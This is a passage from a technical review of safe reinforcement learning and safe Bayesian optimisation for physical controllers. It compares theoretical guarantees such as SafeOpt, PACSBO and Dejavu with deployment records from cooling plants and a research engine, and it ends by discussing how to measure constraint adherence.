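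Slopes can be very steep where a controller becomes unstable. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, give the example of a system that multiplies its state by *a* at each step. A state that starts at 1 is about 0.00005 after 100,000 steps if *a* = 0.9999, but about 22,000 if *a* = 1.0001. If the margin depended directly on that final state, a valid L would exceed 100 million, and LoSBO could test only parameters very close to its starting point.

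### Estimating the norm from data

PACSBO keeps the confidence band and estimates the norm bound B during the search. A neural network first predicts the norm from the fitted curve and the density of the measurements. The algorithm then generates many random functions that pass through the measurements, up to noise, and computes their norms. B must be at least the average of these norms plus a statistical margin. In an example with a true norm of 1, the required B fell from 5.71 with five measurements to 1.71 with 50.

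The theorem behind this check assumes that the random functions' norms are, on average, at least as large as the true function's norm. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that some functions violate this assumption. The engineer also has to choose a limit on the size of the random functions' coefficients. In one test, the researchers deliberately set this limit too low and gave SafeOpt too small a B. SafeOpt tried an unsafe setting and PACSBO did not. However, the researchers note that the statistical bound is no longer useful with such a low limit, so PACSBO's success there depended on the neural network, which has no guarantee. PACSBO also tuned the controller of a real inverted pendulum in 15 trials without a failure.

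The 2025 successor sets B to roughly the 80th largest norm among 1,000 random functions, or to the neural network's estimate if that is higher. It also estimates separate norms for small regions around the tested controller parameters, so a steep drop elsewhere need not make the search more cautious. With the researchers' settings, the theorem gives a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.99 = 89.1%, at 99% confidence, that a whole tuning run is safe. This allows a failure in about one run in nine, far more than the 1% that Fiedler and colleagues set for SafeOpt.

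The proof assumes that the norms of the true function and the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. But the true function is fixed, and nobody knows what distribution it might have come from. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the assumption imposes a prior belief on the function. The new method therefore replaces a guess about one number with a guess about a distribution, which the data can narrow down.

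The estimate was below the true norm for two of 200 artificial functions, well within the 10% that the theorem allows. The researchers had built these functions from random kernel curves, much like those the algorithm generates, so the test provides little evidence about other kinds of functions. They also adjusted simulated robot policies after changing the environment, for example by adding wind to a lunar lander. Their algorithm improved the reward in all six tasks without a violation, while SafeOpt with a small B often failed. All 30 trials on a real pendulum were also safe.

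### Accepting a set share of unsafe trials

Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, drop all assumptions about the safety function. Their method, SAFE-BOCP, uses online conformal prediction, which adjusts a model's uncertainty band using feedback on earlier decisions. This keeps the violation rate, here the share of trials with an unsafe setting, at or below a chosen value α over the whole run.

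If the safety measurements have no noise, the limit on the violation rate always holds. With noise, it holds with probability at least 1−δ, provided that the engineer knows a bound on how often large measurement errors occur. The method then becomes more cautious to allow for these errors. Zhang and colleagues' safety guarantee therefore does not require B, L or a correct kernel, but it does require this error bound when measurements are noisy.

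With α = 0.1, a run of 30 trials may include three unsafe ones. This can be acceptable if a failed trial only wastes time, but not if it destroys a quadrotor. Lowering α until no unsafe trials are allowed would still not give SafeOpt's guarantee without SafeOpt's assumptions. If the safety function could have any shape, any untested setting might be unsafe, so the algorithm could meet this limit with certainty only by staying with settings already known to be safe.

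## Cooling plants and engines run without a formal guarantee

SafeOpt's theorem depends on constants that engineers can rarely supply. Some engineers run a learned controller on a working machine without a theorem, add practical safeguards and count the constraint violations.

Few published records of this kind exist. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) notes that evidence from deployments has not kept pace with increasingly sophisticated algorithms. The best-known early claim is that neural network recommendations cut Google's cooling energy by 40%. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports that this claim drew criticism for lacking peer review and reproducibility.

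Three later papers describe deployments in more detail. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials by DeepMind and Google at two sites, a university campus and a building with shops, flats and a clinic. The agent chose settings for the chiller plant, which makes the cold water that cools the buildings. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that controlled the air-cooling units in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Engine Control* (Bedei, Koch and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent trained directly on a single-cylinder research engine. The engine ignites its fuel by compression alone, which is efficient but hard to control because hot gas left over from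 one combustion cycle affects the next.

| | Chiller plants (Luo and colleagues) | Server rooms (Zhan and colleagues) | Engine (Bedei and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | 59 on actions, 24 on measured quantities such as water temperature | Cold-aisle temperature of 25 °C | Pressure rise of 5 bar per degree of crank rotation; no misfires |
| Time under learned control | Alternate days for three months at each site | Over 2,000 hours | About 1.1 engine hours until training converged |
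| Violations | Some, at a rate similar to the comparison controller's | None | 19 in one validation run |
| Comparison controller | Hand-written rules | Conventional feedback control (PID) | Neural network without a pressure limit |

### How the engineers restrained the controllers

On the chiller plants, the agent considered up to 100,000 combinations of settings every five minutes. It generated only combinations that satisfied the 59 action constraints, so it could never recommend one that broke them. The other 24 constraints concern what the plant does next, which the agent had to predict. Ten neural networks forecast the highest or lowest value of each constrained quantity over the next 15 minutes, and the agent discarded an action if

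μ + σ > u,

where μ is the networks' mean forecast, σ their disagreement and u the limit. (For a lower limit, the signs are reversed.) With a water temperature limit of 45 °F and a mean forecast of 44.6 °F, the agent could use an action if σ was 0.3 but not if it was 0.6. Among the remaining actions, it usually took the one with the best energy forecast, after a penalty for disagreement. In 5% of decisions it tried a promising but less certain one.

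Luo and colleagues say it is impossible to guarantee that hard constraints on future measurements will hold. Their filter relies on accurate forecasts, and the early forecasts were wrong. The rule-based controller had rarely varied its settings, so the networks learned to predict from the state of the plant alone. Their forecasts were therefore the same for every action and could not separate safe actions from unsafe ones. The engineers discovered this by checking the networks against a few dozen known relationships, such as the extra energy that a second chiller uses at low load. To fix it, they selected the networks' inputs by hand and trained only on data from the agent's own operation. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes the same shortage of varied data in data centres under routine control.

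Several safeguards did not depend on the networks. Hand-written rules determined how many chillers to run. The building's management system checked each recommendation and could change it. If the agent broke a constraint by more than a set tolerance, or found no permitted action, control returned automatically to the rule-based controller. Either company could also switch the agent off. An operator at Trane, which supplied the management system, then had to switch it back on by hand.

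Zhan and colleagues trained their policy entirely on past operating data, about 20 months from one room and 15 from the other. The reward includes a weighted penalty of ln(1 + exp(T − 25)) for each sensor's temperature T. Before weighting, the penalty is 0.05 at 22 °C, 0.69 at 25 °C and 1.31 at 26 °C. It discourages the policy from approaching the limit but does not forbid crossing it. Another training term keeps the policy close to the actions in the data.

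The data centre's operator also restricted the researchers to controlling four units per room at first, then six, before allowing them to control all ten or eleven. The remaining units stayed under PID control, which adjusts each unit in response to its own sensors.

The controller also averages each command with the previous four. If the policy raises a fan from 50% to 80%, the fan receives 56%, 62%, 68%, 74% and finally 80%, so the full increase arrives 20 minutes after the first step. The averaging prevents erratic commands but slows the response to a sudden rise in temperature.

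The engine needed a faster safeguard, since it completes a combustion cycle every 80 milliseconds and one bad command can damage it. Before training, a separate program explored the engine for 68,000 cycles. It started from stable fuel and valve settings, moved outwards in fixed directions and turned back when the pressure rose too fast or the engine misfired. It used the points where it turned back to estimate a limit for each direction, with separate estimates for different states of the previous cycle.

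During training, a monitor finds the explored directions closest to the agent's proposed action, takes a weighted average of their limits and adds a tolerance of 0.15. If the average is 0.70 and the proposed action is 1.0 away from the stable settings, the monitor moves the action back along the same line to a distance of 0.85.

This monitor permits actions slightly beyond the estimated limit, whereas the safety filters with proofs leave a margin for uncertainty inside the safe set. Bedei and colleagues consider the overshoot acceptable because they set the limits conservatively and wanted the agent to learn from small violations. They chose the tolerance by trial and error. Finding the limits also required crossing them during exploration, and the violation counts for the trained policy exclude those crossings.

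### What the logs recorded

Luo and colleagues report energy savings of about 9% and 13% "while satisfying system constraints". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) attributes the 9% to the campus and the 13% to the mixed-use building. In the detailed results for one site, however, the agent satisfied the 24 predicted constraints only "most of the time", about as often as the rule-based controller did. The comparison is fair because the two controllers alternated daily, so they faced similar weather and demand.

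The constraints changed during the trials. The engineers worked with Trane to correct limits that were so tight that both controllers broke them. They also relaxed limits that stopped the agent from doing what the rule-based controller already did. These corrections were sensible, since the building managers had never had to write their limits as formulas before. But they mean that a violation rate averaged over the trial mixes stricter and looser versions of the same constraint.

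Sensor drift adds another uncertainty. In one example, a plant's 45 °F limit applied to the thermometer reading on the main supply pipe, but the chiller's own thermometer read 2 °F higher. The agent learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which brought the supply reading to exactly 45 °F. If the supply thermometer was the faulty one, the water was too warm even though the logged readings met the limit.

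In the server rooms, Zhan and colleagues found no violation of the 25 °C limit in over 2,000 hours. The cooling units used 14% to 21% less energy per unit of server energy than under PID control. In one two-day comparison, the learned controller kept the cold aisles slightly cooler than PID control did, so the savings did not require running closer to the limit. It ran the fans more slowly and opened the water valves a little further. Fan power rises with the cube of fan speed, so a fan that runs 7% slower uses about 20% less power.

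The PID controller also kept the cold aisles below 25 °C during a separate 14-day run. The learned controller therefore saved energy without a visible loss of safety, but the runs do not show that it was safer than conventional control. Both controllers may have had a wide margin below the limit. A smaller test installation with 22 servers showed clearer differences between methods because the researchers lowered the limit there to 22 °C. Over six hours at each of three server loads, their controller never exceeded that limit, while two other reinforcement learning methods used less energy but controlled temperature poorly.

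On the engine, the trained policy exceeded the pressure limit in 19 cycles of a validation run, by an average of 0.61 bar. The comparison controller exceeded it in 330 cycles, by an average of 1.18 bar. That controller targets a fixed combustion timing and has no mechanism for limiting pressure, so it is a weak standard for constraint adherence. It followed the requested engine load more accurately than the policy did.

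Bedei and colleagues write that their policy "consistently adheres" to the limit. The published plot covers between 800 and 1,000 cycles, so the violation rate is about 2% of cycles. At 1,500 revolutions per minute, that is around 1,000 violations per operating hour. Neither figure is misleading if its unit is clear, but the hourly one is more useful for assessing accumulated wear.

A second experiment casts doubt on the figure of 19. In it, Bedei and colleagues trained the policy further to use more ethanol. At the start of the experiment, what they describe as the same policy exceeded the limit 159 times in a validation run, by 0.74 bar on average. Load tracking, stability and efficiency were almost unchanged from the first run. Bedei and colleagues do not explain why the limit was exceeded more often. The monitor was off in the second experiment because its measurements did not cover the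 new fuel mixtures, which may be the reason if it was still on in the first validation. Engine drift is another possible cause.

Violations then fell to 64 after 60,000 more training cycles and to 4 after 120,000, still without the monitor. Bedei and colleagues had reduced the random variation in the agent's actions so that the policy changed slowly. As violations fell, the load tracking error rose from 0.139 to 0.237 bar. The improvement was also measured in only one training run.

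### What 2,000 clean hours support

If violations arrive independently at a constant rate, T hours of continuous operation without one give an upper bound of about 3/T violations per hour at 95% confidence, just as n trials without a failure give a bound of about 3/n per trial. For 2,000 hours, the bound is 0.0015 violations per hour, or about 13 a year. To support a rate below one a year, the plant would have to run for about 26,000 hours, or three years, without a violation.

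The 2,000 hours also combine different experiments. In the main comparison with PID control, the learned controller ran all of a room's cooling units for only about 79 hours, 24 in one room and 55 in the other. Those hours alone are compatible with 0.038 violations per hour, or about 330 a year. The 14-day run was much longer, but the learned controller ran only four of the room's ten units.

Whether 13 violations a year is acceptable depends on the size of each one. A cold aisle that reaches 25.2 °C for five minutes is probably harmless, but one that reaches 35 °C can damage equipment or shut down servers. A bound on the number of violations does not distinguish between the two.

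The assumption that violations are independent is doubtful for a cooling plant. Neighbouring hours share the same weather, server load and equipment faults, so violations are likely to cluster. If conditions were constant within each week and varied only between weeks, 2,000 hours would amount to 12 independent trials. The upper bound on weeks with a violation would then be 22%, or about 11 weeks a year, and each of those weeks could include many violations.

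A constant rate is equally doubtful. The long runs with all units under learned control took place between late October and mid-November, so they provide little evidence about a plant in a July heatwave. Luo and colleagues ran their trials in the season between warm and cool weather, which exposed the agent to a range of temperatures. Their agent saved the least energy when the weather was hot and the load was high, because the equipment was already near its maximum capacity and the agent had few options. A cooling plant also has the least room to correct a mistake in those conditions.

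Retraining also changes the controller, so hours logged before and after it come from different versions. Luo and colleagues retrained their networks every day, so a three-month record covers dozens of slightly different controllers. Zhan and colleagues suggest retraining every few months. Hours without violations under an old version are evidence about a new one only if the two behave alike, which the operator would have to check.

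### The fallback's share of the record

In all three deployments, safeguards outside the learned policy helped prevent violations, so the logs reflect the policy and its safeguards together. In one group of engine operating conditions, the monitor replaced 88.5% of the agent's actions after 2,000 training cycles, so a log of engine pressure from the early cycles would mostly reflect the monitor's decisions. The share of replaced actions fell to 53.2% after 12,500 cycles and 12.9% after 27,000.

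A fallback can give an unsafe policy a record with no violations. If a policy would cause a violation once every 100 hours and its fallback prevents 95% of them, the fallback has to act about 20 times in 2,000 hours and has more than a one-in-three chance of succeeding every time. If the operator then removes the fallback as unnecessary, the policy causes about 88 violations a year.

An operator who keeps the fallback can reasonably rely on the combined record of agent and fallback. Anyone who wants to loosen the fallback or use the policy elsewhere needs to know the number of interventions as much as the number of violations. Bedei and colleagues publish the monitor's replacement rate. Luo and colleagues mention that the plant sometimes rejected their agent and returned to the rules, but they don't count these events. Each automatic return also cuts a violation short, so the log understates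 how long the agent alone would have stayed outside the limit.

Similarly, if the four learned units in the server rooms had supplied too little cold air, the units still under PID control could have responded to the warmer air. This protection disappeared when the policy took over every unit, so the hours with partial control are weaker evidence about full control than their number suggests.

### Operating hours against theorems

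Operators have good reason to trust hours of operation on real equipment over theorems about simplified plants. The chiller agent dealt with missing data, stuck sensors, heat exchangers that gradually became dirty, and sets of constraints that no action could satisfy. The engine had valve faults and misfires during training. Proofs usually assume that such events don't happen, whereas operation on the real machine includes any that occur. A theorem with the wrong disturbance bound could protect an operator less than a tested switch back to the old controller.

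The argument is strongest for routine operation. If a cooling fault occurs once a year on average and the learned controller always handles it badly, there is still about an 80% chance that 2,000 hours include no such fault, so the controller would probably have a clean record. A theorem that covers the fault would help if its assumptions describe the fault correctly.

Engineers can also create difficult conditions instead of waiting for them, as Zhan and colleagues did with the stricter limit on their test installation. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling of supercomputers, sets out a plan that moves an agent from simulation to a small physical test rig, then to "shadow mode" at a real data centre, and then to supervised control of non-critical equipment. In shadow mode, an agent typically recommends actions that the plant does not carry out. This can reveal an absurd recommendation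 during a rare event, but it cannot show how the plant would have responded to a plausible one.

*SafeOR-Gym* (2025) is a benchmark of nine industrial planning and scheduling problems with no uncertainty about the plant and every constraint stated exactly in formulas. Even with the constraints known exactly, the safe reinforcement learning algorithms tested on it had very mixed results, coping with some problems and showing fundamental limitations on others.

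The comparison also suggests that the absence of violations in the server rooms was partly due to the task. A simple feedback controller also kept the server room within its limit, and a room that gets slightly too warm can be cooled again within minutes, whereas a production plan that uses more raw material than the factory has cannot be carried out.

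## Testing each policy on production data before deployment

The operators of the cooling plants had to run their learned controllers to find out how often they broke a limit. A statistical test can estimate a new policy's cost before the policy runs on the plant, using data that a trusted policy collected there. The guarantee depends on those data and how the engineer collected them, but it doesn't require a model of the dynamics.

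### Reweighting a trusted policy's data

Suppose a machine's trusted policy, called the baseline, chooses at random between running fast (20% of steps) and running slowly (80%). An engineer wants to know the expected cost of a candidate policy that runs fast in 40% of steps. The candidate chooses "fast" 0.4/0.2 = 2 times as often as the baseline and "slow" 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 times as often. To correct for this difference, the engineer multiplies each cost recorded under the baseline by these ratios, called importance weights, for all actions up to that step.

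The table shows the calculation for an episode of two steps, without discounting, in which each fast step costs 1.

| Recorded actions | Probability under the baseline | Weight after step 1 | Weight after step 2 | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, fast | 0.04 | 2 | 4 | 2 + 4 = 6 |
| Fast, slow | 0.16 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Slow, fast | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Slow, slow | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0 |

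The average weighted cost is 0.04 × 6 + 0.16 × 2 + 0.16 × 1.5 = 0.80. This equals the candidate's expected cost of 2 × 0.4, although the candidate never ran. The dynamics cancel out of the weights because they contribute the same factor to an episode's probability under both policies.

The method works only if the baseline sometimes takes every action the candidate might take. If a controller always reacts the same way, its data contain no information about the alternatives. The rule-based controller on the chiller plants would have been a poor baseline because it rarely varied its settings.

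Weights also multiply across time steps, so they can become enormous in long episodes. In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) simulated a car that has to climb out of a valley, with 20 steps per episode and returns between 0 and 1. The largest possible weighted return was more than a billion, but among 100,000 episodes the largest observed was 316 and the average was 0.191. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, a 2017 paper on a rival method, says that importance sampling needs no model but fails on problems with long horizons.

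### High-confidence policy improvement

Standard confidence bounds depend on the largest possible value, so a possible value of a billion makes them useless. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh cap every weighted return at a threshold chosen using a twentieth of the data. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the return stays valid. On the 100,000 car episodes, the 95% lower bounds were as follows.

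| Method | Lower bound on the return |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein inequality | −129,703 |
| Anderson's inequality | 0.055 |
| Bound with a cut-off | 0.154 |

The same cut-off would be dangerous in an upper bound on cost, because it would understate the highest-cost episodes. A designer can avoid this by computing a lower bound on the cost saved, which is the largest possible cost minus the actual cost.

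*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents HCPI, a method that uses such a bound to decide whether to adopt a new policy. HCPI uses a fifth of the recorded episodes to find one candidate and the rest to calculate a lower bound on its performance. It adopts the candidate if the bound reaches the required performance and otherwise returns no solution. The split is necessary because testing two candidates on the same data can double the probability of accepting a bad one.

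The exact bound requires a lot of data. In an advertising simulator fitted to a company's website data, it took 2 million episodes to show with 95% confidence that a policy with a true return of 0.086 was better than one with 0.0765. Collecting that many episodes is feasible for a website with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day but not for most machines. *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (2020) gives a figure of up to 10 million episodes for a tight bound of this kind.

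### Exact and approximate bounds

HCPI can also use two approximate bounds that need less data. Student's t-test assumes that the average weighted return follows a normal distribution. The bootstrap draws 2,000 new samples from the recorded returns and measures how much their averages vary. On the car task, the exact bound allowed an improvement after 900 episodes, or 400 with a more careful search for candidates, while the bootstrap could allow one after 50.

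Thomas and colleagues compared the measured error rates with the permitted 5%. They first drew samples of 20 to 2,000 values from a skewed distribution with a known mean, repeating each test 100,000 times. Then they counted how often HCPI wrongly accepted a policy in three simulated tasks.

| Test | Exact bound | t-test | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known distribution | 0 | Below 5%, approaching it in large samples | About 5% |
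| Small grid | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | Below 0.6% | Below 0.6% | Below 0.6% |
| Advertising | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The approximate bounds therefore did well, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The known distribution, a gamma with shape 2, exceeds ten times its mean only about once in 23 million draws, whereas the largest weighted return in the car data was over 1,600 times the average. The advertising figures come from only ten runs of each version, and those results are compatible with an error rate of up to 25.9% per run.

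Approximate bounds are especially risky when the constraint concerns a rare event. If 100 episodes with weights of 1 all have zero cost, the data have no spread, so the t-test and the bootstrap both give an upper bound of zero. The exact upper bound on the failure rate after 100 trials with no failures is 3%.

Some later work accepts this risk. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) explicitly gives up strict guarantees to use less data. It also adds a learned model of the dynamics, which can bias the result. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) replaces a driving policy when the bootstrap bound for a new one exceeds the current policy's estimated performance. It describes the improvement as guaranteed with high confidence, but the bootstrap makes the guarantee approximate, and the current policy's estimate also has error.

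Repeated testing weakens even the exact guarantee. The HCPI paper originally stated that the probability of accepting at least one bad policy in k rounds is at most 2δ. In a 2017 correction, Thomas changed this bound to kδ, which reaches 100% after 20 rounds with δ = 0.05. The version used in the experiments also kept its test data after adopting a policy. Because those data had influenced which policy collected the next batch, that version's guarantee holds only until the first change of policy. Thomas and colleagues argue that the resulting error is small compared with how conservative the exact bound is.

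### Seldonian algorithms

HCPI protects a single measure of performance. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, extended the idea to any measure of harm that a user can calculate from recorded outcomes. They call an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if it satisfies

Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ,

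where D is the data, a(D) is the solution that algorithm a returns, and g is positive if that solution is unacceptably harmful. The probability refers to the random data, so it describes how often the algorithm returns an unacceptable solution. The algorithm may also decline to change anything if the data are insufficient.

In the reinforcement learning example, a Seldonian algorithm searches for a better policy for setting the insulin dose that a person with type 1 diabetes injects before meals. The user defines harm as the prevalence of hypoglycaemia over a day, and the new policy must not increase it. In 200 trials with a metabolic simulator, the algorithm never returned a policy that increased hypoglycaemia, and it could find improvements with three to six months of data. A standard algorithm often returned more harmful policies, although its reward also penalised hypoglycaemia.

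For any one amount of data, 200 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.5%. This study, like Kwon and colleagues' study of insulin policies, used only virtual patients. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* presented the framework in *Science* in 2019, when Stanford News (2019) reported that the group was not ready to test the algorithm on real people.

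### Dejavu's test

Tangri and Calliess criticised SPiDR because its guarantee does not apply to the individual policy. Their proposed method, Dejavu, tests every policy before deployment. It trains the candidate in a simulator and tests it on data that a safe baseline collects in the "production" environment, where the candidate is to run. A poor simulator may produce candidates that fail the test or need more data to pass it, but it does not make the test less reliable.

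For each production episode, Dejavu calculates the discounted weighted cost as in the two-step example. It caps the cumulative weight at 2.72. In that example, the cap reduces the weight of 4 and lowers the estimated cost from 0.80 to 0.75. Because Dejavu weights cost directly, the cap makes a candidate look safer than it is. The theorem therefore assumes that no weight exceeds the cap. To keep the weights close to 1, training penalises the candidate for differing from the baseline, as measured by the same KL divergence that CPO uses for its trust region.

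An engineer can check the assumption by calculating the retained mass, which is the average weight after capping. Without the cap, the average would be 1 at every step. In the example, the retained mass falls to 0.95 after the second step, and the missing 0.05 multiplied by the cost of 1 equals the underestimate.

Capping the weight of each action separately would be worse. With a discount factor of 0.99, that cap would have to be below 1.01 to keep the range of possible values manageable over long episodes. Tangri and Calliess show that with a cap of 1, the estimated cost could never exceed the baseline's.

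### A confidence bound from betting

Most confidence bounds hold for a sample size chosen in advance. If an engineer checks such a bound after every batch of data and stops as soon as the candidate policy passes, a false pass becomes more likely. Dejavu uses an anytime-valid confidence sequence, a series of bounds, one for each sample size, that all hold at once with a stated probability.

The construction imitates gambling. Let Y be an episode's weighted cost divided by its largest possible value, so that Y lies between 0 and 1. To test whether the mean of Y could be m, an imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets that Y will be lower. Each episode multiplies the capital by

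1 + λ(m − Y),

where the gambler chooses the stake λ before seeing the episode. If the mean really is m, the game is fair. Ville's inequality then says that the capital ever reaches 1/α with probability at most α. When it does reach 1/α, the engineer can reject m, however often anyone has looked at the data. The upper confidence bound is the boundary between the values rejected so far and the rest.

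If α = 0.05, the capital must reach 20. If m = 0.1 and the stake is the largest that cannot lead to debt, λ = 1/(1−m), each cost-free episode multiplies the capital by 1/0.9. The capital passes 20 after 29 such episodes, the same number the zero-failure bound requires, but a single episode with Y = 1 would permanently reduce it to zero. Dejavu stakes at most half as much, so the worst episode at most halves the capital, but reaching 20 takes at least 56 cost-free episodes.

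The candidate passes if the upper bound, plus an allowance for costs after the recorded episode ends, is at most the cost limit. Candidates with true costs close to the limit need many episodes to pass. In one of the experiments below, the limit is 5 and the largest possible weighted cost is about 272. Tangri and Calliess's formula gives an average of at least 2,100 episodes for a candidate with a true cost of 4 to pass the first test, and at least 700 for one with a true cost of 2. The experiment allowed 1,024 new episodes per test.

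### One error budget for unlimited deployments

Dejavu divides a fixed error budget α among the baselines in shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1. Each share covers all the candidates tested on that baseline's data. With α = 7.5%, the first baseline receives 3.75%. HCPI instead gives every test the same error probability, so the total eventually exceeds 100%.

Half of that, 1.875%, goes to the first candidate, and the rest is reserved for later ones. If the first candidate fails, the second is tested at 0.94% and the third at 0.31%, on the same data plus any new episodes. If the first passes, it becomes the new baseline and its 1.875% carries over to the next test, which is then run at 2.7%. If every candidate keeps passing, the error probability available to each test approaches 4.8% instead of shrinking to zero.

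Carrying over the error probability does not weaken the guarantee. A test can cause a violation only by passing an unsafe candidate, so a test that passes a safe one uses none of the allowed risk. If the candidate was unsafe, a violation has already occurred, and further violations do not affect the guarantee, which bounds only the probability of at least one. The probability that any deployed policy exceeds the cost limit is therefore at most α plus the probability that the initial policy was unsafe.

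This proof requires that nobody use the baseline's production data or test results to design the next candidate for that baseline. An engineer who tightens the simulator's cost limit in response to a failed test breaks this condition, although many engineers would consider that change common sense.

### Four methods in three environments

Tangri and Calliess compared Dejavu with HCPI, CPO and SPiDR. They gave Dejavu a total budget of 10%, with 2.5% for the initial policy and 7.5% for everything after it. The production environment was a simulator with different parameters from the one used in training.

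| | HalfCheetah | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Run fast on two legs | Reach goals among 16 hazards | Cross a 4 × 4 grid |
| Cost of 1 for each | Step above 3.21 m/s | Step in a hazard | Visit to an icy tile |
| Limit on discounted cost | 5 | 8 | 1.4 |
| Main change in production | Motors 10–30% stronger | Motors 10–30% stronger, commands one step late | Moves succeed 30–40% of the time, not 50% |

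All four methods started from the same safe policy in each of 20 training runs with different random seeds. The next table summarises the results.

| Method | Source of new policies | Test before deployment | Cost in production | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dejavu | Simulator | Yes, with a lifetime budget | Within the 10% budget | Highest of the safe methods |
| HCPI | Production data | Yes, at 7.5% per test | Safe | Barely improved |
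| CPO | Production data | No | Often above the limit | Highest |
| SPiDR | Randomised simulators | No | Safe | Lower than Dejavu's |

CPO's violations are unsurprising, since its theorem limits the size of a violation after each update, not its probability. SPiDR's result is more impressive on PointGoal, where its simulators all omitted the command delay, because disagreement between simulators cannot reveal an error they all share. However, Tangri and Calliess tuned SPiDR's penalty separately for each environment. They tried four or five values on three production seeds each and preferred those with the fewest unsafe runs. On a real machine, this tuning could require running unsafe policies. The comparison does not count these trials, so it lists SPiDR as using no production data.

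The comparison with HCPI does not show how much of Dejavu's advantage comes from its test. Dejavu trained each candidate for 4.1 million simulated steps, whereas HCPI made a single CPO update from 64 production episodes. Giving HCPI the same simulator-trained candidates would separate the effect of the test from that of the training. HCPI also lacked a comparable guarantee in this experiment, because each test allowed a 7.5% chance of error, and the bound on the total chance of error exceeds 100% from the 14th test.

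Dejavu used an average of 9.57 million production steps per run on HalfCheetah. A controller that acts every five minutes, like the one on the chiller plants, would need about 90 years to collect that many steps. Tangri and Calliess name sample efficiency as the method's main limitation.

### Whether the runs confirm the 10%

Twenty runs are too few to confirm the budget in any one environment. Tangri and Calliess do not state in the text how many runs ever deployed an unsafe policy. At 95% confidence, the failure probability could be as high as 13.9% if none did and 21.6% if one did. Twenty-nine runs without an unsafe deployment would have supported a claim of less than 10%. Sixty such runs across the three environments would put the average failure probability below 4.9%, but one environment could still be above 10%.

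The experiments also violated the theorem's assumption about the cap. The average retained mass was 0.80 on HalfCheetah, 0.92 on PointGoal and 0.98 on IcyLake, where 1 would mean the cap never applied. If the retained mass were 0.80 at every step of a HalfCheetah episode, the test could miss a cost of up to 20, four times the limit.

The real underestimate is probably much smaller. Weights drift apart over an episode, so the cap mostly affects late steps, which hardly matter after discounting. For example, if the logarithm of the weight follows a random walk and the KL divergence is 0.001 per step, the retained mass is 99.7% after 100 steps and 71% after 1,000. However, the 10% guarantee does not formally cover these runs. An engineer could restore it by adding a valid upper bound on the missing cost to the test, but candidates would then find the test harder to pass.

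On IcyLake, where episodes last at most 100 steps, the published formula gives an allowance of 36.6 for costs after the end of an episode. The limit is 1.4, so no candidate could pass with this allowance included. The program presumably omits it there, which would be justified because an episode that has ended incurs no further cost.

### What production data cannot cover

Dejavu assumes that episodes are independent, start from the same distribution of states and follow fixed dynamics. A robot that returns to its starting position after each task nearly meets these assumptions until its parts wear. A cooling plant violates them because it runs without resets and its conditions change with the seasons. Tangri and Calliess leave systems without resets and systems that change over time to future work.

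The guarantee also covers only the expected cost, so it does not distinguish brief violations in every episode from rare, long ones. *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (2021) extends such bounds to the variance of the return, which would help distinguish them.

A designer can also test a chance constraint by setting the cost to 1 if undesirable behaviour occurred at any time in an episode and 0 otherwise, as Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues suggest. The expected cost is then the probability of an unsafe episode. This test also needs a lot of data. With Dejavu's cap on the weights and the error level of its first test, it would take about 2,160 episodes to show that at most 1% of a candidate's episodes are unsafe, even if the weighted data contained no violations.

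## How to measure constraint adherence

Dejavu's test determines whether one policy's expected cost is below a limit. A full study of constraint adherence also has to show how serious the violations are, whether another training run would give the same result, and whether the guarantee's assumptions held while the controller ran.

### Start with the constraint in the guarantee

The main measurement should be the quantity the guarantee bounds. The last column of the table applies only if the guarantee's assumptions held during the test.

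| Constraint | Main measurement | Result that contradicts the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Expected-cost | Mean cost per episode, with the theorem's discount factor and episode length | A confidence interval for the mean that lies entirely above d |
| Chance | Share of episodes with a violation | A lower confidence bound on that share above δ |
| Hard | Number of violations of any size | One violation |

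For a chance constraint, the observed violation rate alone can be misleading. If δ is 5% and three of 20 episodes have a violation, the observed rate is 15%. But a controller that fails in exactly 5% of episodes has a 7.5% chance of three or more failures in 20, so the result is only weak evidence against the guarantee. Four failures would be stronger evidence, because the chance of four or more is 1.6%.

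Mean cost is a poor measure of adherence to a hard constraint. In *GUARD*, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) set the cost limit to zero for every safe algorithm because they wanted no violations. CPO, PCPO and the Lagrangian methods still struggled to achieve this. A mean cost above zero shows that the constraint was violated, but not in how many episodes.

### Frequency, depth and duration

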